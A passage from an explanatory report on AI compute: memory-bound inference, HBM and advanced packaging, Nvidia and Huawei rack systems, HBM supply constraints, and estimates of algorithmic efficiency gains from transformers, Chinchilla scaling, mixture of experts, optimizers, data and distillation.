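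The last row of the table is optimistic because it leaves out the cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model refer back to earlier text without processing it again. Each user has a separate cache, so the chip can't share one read among users. Suppose an AI agent's long working history takes up 10 GB. A B200 with 180 GB of memory can then hold the 35 GB of weights and the caches of 14 such agents. The chip has to read all of this in each round, which produces one token per agent. That limits it to about 46 rounds, or 640 tokens in total, per second, which is 1% of what its peak speed suggests, and doubling the peak speed would not raise this limit.

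Benchmark results for Nvidia's newest rack system, Vera Rubin NVL72, show the same trade-off. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons published them in November 2026, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarizes them. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 and typically waited several seconds for the first token.

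Training can speed up much less than text generation. Real training runs fall short of the 100% in the table because some steps involve little arithmetic and because the chips must keep exchanging results. Removing every delay would make a run at 40% utilization at most 2.5 times as fast. By the same calculation, the limit for a chip that generates text at 1% of its peak is a factor of 100.

### Stacked memory, interposers and multi-die packages

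Ordinary memory chips sit on a circuit board some centimeters from the processor, and the space on the board limits the number of wires between them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this limit by stacking eight or more memory dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) and running thousands of tiny vertical connections through the stack. A B200 has eight stacks of a type called HBM3e, each of which sends data over 1,024 wires at once and delivers about a trillion bytes per second.

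A circuit board can't carry wires fine enough to connect a processor to its HBM stacks, so they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, with dense wiring printed on it. Nvidia uses TSMC's version of this packaging, CoWoS. The wiring on an interposer is coarse compared with a modern transistor, so older lithography can print it.

Better memory alone can improve a chip's performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and peak speed as the H100, but its memory grew from 80 to 141 GB and its bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 trillion bytes per second. By the roofline rule, the higher bandwidth makes it up to 43% faster at generating text for the same number of users, and the extra capacity lets it serve more users.

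Packaging can also join several processor dies. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimeters in one exposure, and Nvidia's largest dies have been close to that for years. Nvidia's B200 puts two dies of about that size in one package, with a link fast enough for software to treat them as a single processor. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, also contains two dies.

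Smaller dies have another advantage when a factory makes many defects. If defects fall at random, with an average of one per five square centimeters, about 20% of eight-square-centimeter dies will have no defects, compared with about 45% of four-square-centimeter dies. At that defect rate, a manufacturer can get more than twice as much working silicon from a wafer by making the smaller dies and joining them afterwards. But each die still takes up space on a wafer, so building a bigger processor through packaging requires more silicon from a fab.

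### Racks that work as one processor

Large models do not fit on one package, so the links between packages matter too. PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, rose from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 GB per second in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's NVLink provided 900 GB per second for each H100, seven times as much, but at full speed it usually connected only the eight chips in one server. The GB200 NVL72 of 2024 extends NVLink to 72 chips in a rack, at twice the speed per chip.

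Linking more chips together saves memory because they can share one copy of a model's weights. If the weights take up 400 GB, nine separate servers with eight chips each need nine copies, while a rack of 72 linked chips needs only one. This frees 3,200 GB, enough for another 320 of the 10 GB agents described above.

Racks that link 72 chips also suit mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts. In a small server, each chip has to hold many experts and fetch each one for only a handful of tokens. In a 72-chip rack, each chip holds a few experts and receives tokens for them from users served across the rack, so it does more arithmetic per byte fetched. A post on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki summarizing SemiAnalysis's tests reports large gains of this kind for DeepSeek R1. The gains shrink when the system serves few users very quickly, because the work then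 stays within a single eight-chip server.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei took the same idea further because its chips are weaker. CloudMatrix 384, which it introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C packages. Their dies come from a 7 nm-class process, about one generation behind the one TSMC uses for the GB200, which belongs to its 5 nm family. SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025:

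| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor packages | 72 | 384 | 5.3× |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 180,000 | 300,000 | 1.7× |
| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1× |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9× |

Each Huawei package has less than a third of the speed of an Nvidia one, so the full system compensates by using more of them and fills 16 racks. Copper cables can't carry data that far at the speeds required, so Huawei used 6,912 optical modules, which also draw power. The system uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's and about 1.8 times as much per byte of memory bandwidth, so it compares somewhat better at generating text than at training.

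Huawei's lead in total speed holds only for 16-bit numbers. The GB200 runs twice as fast in 8-bit floating point as in 16-bit, which brings the Nvidia rack to 360,000 trillion operations per second. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

The energy penalty looks less serious in money. At 40% utilization in 16-bit numbers, completing the first section's training run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days would take about 55 Nvidia racks drawing 8 megawatts in total, or 33 CloudMatrix systems drawing 18.5. The CloudMatrix systems would use about 23 million more kilowatt-hours, which would cost under $2 million at 8 cents each. The run's computing would cost about $39 million at the H100 rental price used earlier, so a country with plenty of electricity can afford the extra energy.

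Silicon is the harder constraint. The Nvidia racks contain about 8,000 processor dies, while the Huawei systems contain about 25,000 and more than three times as many HBM stacks as the Nvidia racks. The calculation also assumes equal utilization, which favors Huawei's larger and newer network. Combining older chips makes up for the lack of advanced lithography by using more fab capacity, which a country under export controls may also lack. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center in the United States.

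### Memory grew slowly, inference capacity quickly

For most of the past two decades, memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Epoch AI's data on AI chips from 2010 to 2023, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth little more than 5-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, and it has kept growing. Wing's article puts the increase from the A100 of 2020 to the Rubin generation of 2026 at 56-fold or more for low-precision arithmetic and 11-fold for bandwidth.

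Such comparisons somewhat overstate the memory wall, because part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using numbers with fewer bits, and the same bandwidth also delivers more of these numbers.

Epoch AI's latest finding is surprising given that history. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

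The comparison uses an index that Li (2026) introduced nine days earlier in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index rates each type of chip by how much agentic work it could do, in GB300 equivalents, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Li then combined the ratings with chip sales data. The capacities are modeled, not measured in working data centers. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for agentic work but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. Putting the chips in groups of 72 instead of 8 accounts for a factor of about 1.9 of the difference in capacity.

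The factor of 25 is far larger than the improvement in any single specification, probably because the model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory and only the remainder can hold users' caches. Eight H100s have 640 GB. A 400 GB model leaves 240 GB, enough for 24 agents at 10 GB each. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB, which leaves 1,040 GB, enough for 104 agents. Total memory grew by a factor of 2.25, but the number of agents grew by 4.3. Bandwidth also grew, so each agent still gets a little over 40 tokens per second. The GB300 has even more memory, and a larger model would have left the H100s with almost no room for caches.

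The result in this example also depends heavily on the workload. With a small model and short conversations, the H100s would have plenty of free memory, and the advantage would shrink toward the ratio of the chips' bandwidths or speeds. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes more generally that the ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and capacity vary substantially among agents, depending on the task, the model and the software. If the index lets newer chips run in 4 bits, some of the gain over 8-bit speed comes from the number format rather than from memory or links.

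Nvidia's own tests are roughly consistent with Li. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold gain for a GB300 rack over the H100's generation on AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of agentic work. Nvidia's figure for the next generation deserves more caution. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin NVL72 over GB300 NVL72. Such a maximum can be very large if the test demands a speed per user that the older system can barely reach, because the older system can then serve very few users.

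Peak speed has become a poor guide to how many AI agents a stock of chips can run. A rule based only on operations per second treats an H100 and an H200 as equals. A training-compute threshold is less affected, since it counts operations however long the chips wait for data. But reinforcement learning, now a regular part of training, requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers, and better memory and connections between chips let a developer generate more of them in the same time.

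### The factories behind memory and packaging

These gains require factories, though not smaller transistors in the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory dies for HBM in their own fabs, using advanced lithography. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory. Interposers are also made from wafers. More parts are lost in assembly. If a package has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and each is attached successfully 99% of the time, about one package in ten fails, and a single failure can ruin the nine good parts as well.

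Shortages have moved accordingly. A March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names advanced packaging and HBM, "not logic dies" (the processors themselves), as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. PulseAugur's *epoch.ai*, a digest of Epoch AI's work, reports that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Industry analysts put it at roughly 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 75,000 or more a year later, and expected it to pass 100,000 by the end of 2026. Capacity can grow this quickly, by the standards of chip manufacturing, because packaging lines are cheaper and faster to build than advanced fabs. HBM production is slower to expand because it requires building new memory fabs or diverting wafers from other products.

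Operators can also get more output from the HBM they already have. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested a server of eight B300 chips on coding agents for eight hours per configuration. Nexithon Technologies reports that with HBM alone, 60% of the work of processing prompts was repeated on text the system had already processed. Storing the results of that earlier processing on shared flash drives raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. WEKA sells such storage, and the gain depends on agents returning to the same long histories, which coding agents do constantly.

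China's position is weakest in HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls cut off the supply. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce around 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Public estimates of Chinese packaging capacity are scarcer, but several domestic firms, including JCET and SJ Semiconductor, offer interposer-type packaging. SemiAnalysis considered HBM the tighter limit on Huawei's production.

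Two million stacks would be enough for about 650 CloudMatrix systems, with the combined 16-bit speed of some 200,000 H100s. Broadcom, the American company that produces Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the forecast for CXMT was about right, a year of Chinese HBM production supports about a tenth of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in that quarter.

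## Algorithms that need less training compute

Better chips, memory and packaging supply more operations, while better training methods reduce the number that a model needs.

### Measuring the saving

Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old training method reaches a certain loss with C operations. If a new method reaches the same loss with only

C / f(C)

operations, then f(C) is the gain from switching. The more efficient algorithm in the first section's example had a gain of 4. "Method" covers everything except the amount of computation, including the design of the network, the training settings and the balance between model size and data.

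Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT, write the gain as a function of C because it can differ between small and large runs. Loss usually falls as a power of compute:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The floor is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the method. If two methods differ only in A, the better one saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so a method that saves a factor of three on a small test model also saves a factor of three on the largest. If the new method has a higher exponent, α′, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′), so a small test understates what the method saves in a large run.

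### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, overwriting part of it at each step. A transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a record of every earlier token and looks up the relevant ones. This is probably why it makes better use of extra size and extra text. A transformer can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps chips busier. That raises utilization but does not count towards f, which only compares numbers of operations.

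Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. The exponent α, which relates loss to training compute, was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations to match a transformer trained with about 10^15, and 29 times as many as a transformer to reach a lower loss. By these fits, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

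### Balancing model size and data

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Later work traced the difference mostly to the OpenAI study's use of small models and its way of counting parameters.

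Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of the older advice with DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the two rules give very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
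|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The Kaplan model is nearly nine times as large but is trained on too little data. A run balanced by the Chinchilla rule would reach the same loss with about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, a 3.7-fold gain. This gain also grows with scale, and the same formula gives about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and about 46 at the EU threshold of 10^25. But nobody would now train at that scale by Kaplan's rule, and a developer can correct the balance only once.

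### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few experts to process each token, whereas an ordinary (dense) model uses all its parameters for every token.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group on the same trillion tokens. The one with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters.

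| Model | Active parameters | Operations (6 × active parameters × tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 17.5 billion in total | 0.85 billion | 5.1 × 10^21 |
| Dense model with similar performance | 6.1 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Dense model with the same total size | 17.5 billion | 1.05 × 10^23 |

The mixture-of-experts model needs about 7 times fewer operations than a dense model that performs equally well, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 7. A dense model of the same total size would need about 21 times as many operations, but it would also perform better, because most of the mixture-of-experts network is inactive for any given token and each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it. An earlier model, DeepSeekMoE, shows the same pattern. It has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token, a ratio of 5.7, but it performs like a dense model with 7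 billion parameters, so its gain is about 2.5.

Researchers disagree about whether the gain grows with scale. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the gain rises as the compute budget grows and as the active share of the network shrinks. Their formula, fitted to much smaller runs, predicted the sevenfold gain before they trained the model in the table, which is good evidence for it. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2, based on older comparisons. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, considers this too low and cites another study that estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 operations. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), examines when adding experts mainly changes constants like A rather than exponents. Where that holds,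 the gain would stay about the same at every scale.

### Optimizers

The optimizer is the part of the training algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for years, calculates the change to each weight separately. Muon, which appeared in 2024, calculates the changes for a whole matrix of weights together. It averages recent gradients into one matrix and, in effect, splits that matrix into independent directions of change, each with its own strength. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary update moves the weights almost entirely in the first direction. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weaker directions and needs fewer training steps.

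Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, notes that developers have increasingly switched from the AdamW optimizer to Muon since 2025. The Chinese lab Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The size of the saving is less certain. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's operations, a roughly twofold gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW much more carefully and found that the gain from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In one widely copied recipe, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, so many of the claimed twofold gains probably came from poorly tuned baselines.

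In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the decline to poor settings for the larger models. When they adjusted the settings to each model's width and depth, the gain stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They also show that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute, so small differences in loss can greatly change the estimated gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts Muon's gain at 1.55 for mixture-of-experts models, with nearly the same exponent as AdamW. On this evidence, Muon saves roughly a third of the operations, regardless of the run's size. But these three studies tested models with fewer than 1.5 billion active parameters, so the figure for the largest models is still a guess.

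Training with fewer operations does not always take less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which tests small models, the optimizer Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW trained the language models in less time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time in its standard code. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces this overhead to below 10%.

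Small changes to an optimizer can also reduce training compute. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Apte weakened this pull late in training, and a model with 932 million parameters reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The change takes a few lines of code and no extra computation. If it works as well on large models, it would save about as much compute as the switch to Muon.

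### Choosing the data

Training uses as many operations on a token of spam as on a token from a textbook. Filtering removes text that teaches the model little, so more of the computation goes to useful text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gain from better data with the gain from better training recipes. They combined public recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. They measured the gains by scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. They estimated the joint gain at about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

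The gain from filtering may shrink in larger runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, with five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped small models, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text, given enough passes through it. They also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model must train on it many times, and a large model can learn to ignore junk. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a scrape of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could give better results from about 10^30 operations. That is 100,000 times the EU threshold, so filtering still makes sense for today's runs.

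### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can supply a probability for every possible token. The student therefore learns more from each example, including which wrong answers are nearly right. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

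That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer who had to train the teacher first would spend 103%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Apple, measured this trade-off with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a budget that grows with the size of the student. With enough data and compute, ordinary training did at least as well. A better teacher does not always help, because a weak student may be unable to learn from it. Distillation therefore mostly helps developers who follow others, since they can use existing models as teachers. Whether a regulatory threshold counts the teacher's operations is a legal question.

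### Adding up a decade of gains

An earlier study, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, estimated the total efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one modern component at a time for an alternative and measuring how many more operations the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

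| Modern component | Replacement | Gain from the modern component |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding (marks word order) | The 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation (a step inside each layer) | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified rescaling formula | The older formula | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

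Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching away from LSTMs, predicts a total gain of 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. For four changes made since 2017, the product was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T and make the new engine look more important than it was. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gave a gain of 2.7x for the four changes, much closer to the prediction.

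Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers (which split text into tokens) raises the total for small models to about 76. To explain a gain in the thousands, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
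| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes together give a factor of about 1,300 out of a total of 3,360, which is 88% on a log scale. They are also the two changes whose gains grow with scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

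None of the gains in this last table comes from an experiment at that scale. The factor of 352 extends a trend measured on tiny models, the factor of 3.7 comes from DeepMind's formula, and the mixture-of-experts factor comes from other papers. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents change the total greatly. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

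### Who benefits

If gains grow with scale, developers with more compute benefit most from better algorithms. The measured exponents imply that ten times as much compute lowers an LSTM's loss above the floor by 14% and a transformer's by 19%, so the switch to transformers made a lead in compute more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a run of 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from Moore's law over ten years. Using figures from an earlier version of their paper, Forethought calculates that the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the trend, but would have been 155-fold for one that stayed at 10^18 operations.

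Whether an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with compute depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer's gain over an LSTM appears to grow with compute, but its gain over a dense transformer could be a constant factor of 2.

Large developers may also be more likely to discover such methods, because an algorithm that helps only at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the most important innovations work best with a lot of compute. A reply on LessWrong objects that researchers first developed, at tiny scale, the three largest advances the paper identifies. Both claims can be true of the transformer, since a small laboratory could have invented it even if only a large one could fully exploit it.

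### Doubts about the evidence

The comparison also depends on how good the LSTMs were, not just on the long extrapolation. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and the transformer's advantage would probably be larger on long texts, where the LSTM's fixed-size memory has to hold more.

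The finding that the other changes have little effect at any scale is also less certain than it looks. The exponent was 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The paper treats these as practically equal, but if the trends are extrapolated from 10^15 to 10^22 operations, even that difference would roughly double the gain.

Patel and Han's result supports the study's finding that changes to the model bring modest savings at small scale. They found a gain of 3.7 from six years of better recipes, in runs of up to 10^19 operations. But they also found a gain of 12 from data, while Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at no more than 3 and left it out of their total. Part of the difference comes from using test scores instead of loss. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to models served mainly to keep training stable as models grew, which made larger runs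 possible, rather than to save operations.

The study stops at 2023, before Muon and the more recent work on mixture of experts, and it covers only the main training run. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees signs that new optimizers and model designs have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning after the main run varies with compute. Epoch AI notes that models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale.

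## How fast algorithmic efficiency is improving

Published estimates of the annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. Some of that spread is ordinary uncertainty, but more of it arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different quantities. For example, a year of progress saves much less compute for a developer trying to build the world's best model than for one trying to match last year's best model.

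### A regression over eleven years

The best-known estimate, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year. They used more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model, they had the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on a standard test text. Newer models did better, but they were also larger and trained on more text, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate how much of the improvement came from something other than size and data.

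They used a formula like DeepMind's in the previous section, but let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

loss = floor + A / (N × e^(g × t))^a + B / (D × e^(h × t))^b

N and D are again parameters and tokens, and t is years since a starting date. The regression finds the rates g and h that best fit the data. These rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 7.6 months, or fell by a factor of 3 a year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for the halving time of about 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. The 22,000-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain is about a factor of 2.5 a year over the eleven years, which is within that interval.

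The formula assumes steady progress and the same saving for small and large training runs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains grew with scale, a single yearly factor averages together very different gains across developers. The data also end in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of improvement.

Patel and Han retrained models with recipes from 2019 to 2025, which avoids having to separate the effects of size and date statistically. Even if their gains from data and from training recipes multiply in full, the total is 44-fold, or only about 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is the most controlled, but it is also the furthest from the models that regulators care about, since its training runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU threshold.

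### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Loss on a fixed text misses most of what developers add after the main training run. Benchmark scores capture it, but a benchmark is useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

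score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The zero point is WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, with its slope set to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, which separates the two models much better. Because many models have taken several of the tests, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one.

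The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without any information about dates or compute. Even so, the capability of the best models rises almost linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these capability estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Estimating efficiency gains from a capability trend also requires figures for training compute. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates of algorithmic progress as higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with it. A somewhat higher rate is to be expected, because benchmark scores rise with improvements that take little training compute and barely affect loss.

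Measuring each model's capability with a single number is a simplification. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Two models with equal capability on the index can therefore differ considerably in the skill that worries a regulator.

### Catching up with an existing model

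The factor of 60 at the top of the first section's range estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The calculation combines Epoch AI's training compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that threshold with the least compute.

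| Score threshold | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16× |
| 10 | 70× |
| 15 | 11× |
| 20 | 9× |
| 25 | 210× |
| 30 | 17× |
| 35 | 26× |
| 40 | 16× |
| 45 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2× |
| 55 | 11× |
| 60 | 6× |

The median is 16 a year. A weighted average of the logarithms gives 57, usually rounded to 60. This average excludes the top three thresholds because each is based on only two or three models.

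The average of 60 depends heavily on the threshold at 45, where six models released within seven months produce an absurdly high yearly rate. Without that threshold, the same weights give an average of about 25. Critics pointed to this instability and to xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute to reach its score and so made later models look very efficient. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Some index scores for older models are also estimates made by an unknown method. Newer models have probably been trained more on material resembling the benchmarks, and many of them use long chains of reasoning, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

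The median has held up better than the average. One critic's forecast started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 and was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The critic expected the least training compute needed to score 65 to fall to about 3 × 10^23 operations a year later, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% range from about 4-fold to 63-fold. The estimate's author expected a reduction of about 20-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Both central forecasts are several times the older 3-fold figure but well below 60-fold.

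### Progress at the frontier

Followers can catch up quickly for reasons that do not help the leading developer. They can distil an existing model or use it to write training data, and they know in advance that the goal is reachable. The leader's progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a hypothetical model that nobody built. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from the evaluation group METR, defines the effective-compute gain between two models as the factor by which a developer would have had to increase compute, using the older model's algorithms, to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt those algorithms.

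A company can estimate how much more efficient its algorithms have become by extending the scaling curve of its old ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the old curve, the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient.

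Part of that factor may exist only because the company also trained a bigger model. To remove that part, the company would train the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 compute budget of 10^25. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain at constant scale is 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumoured gains of tenfold a year inside AI companies come from the first calculation. The larger factor applies to a developer whose compute budget is growing, and the smaller one to a developer held at a fixed amount of compute.

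### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders have rarely had the data for either calculation. OpenAI released part of it on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, measured before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed that developers compare models on this measure and base shared safety standards on it.

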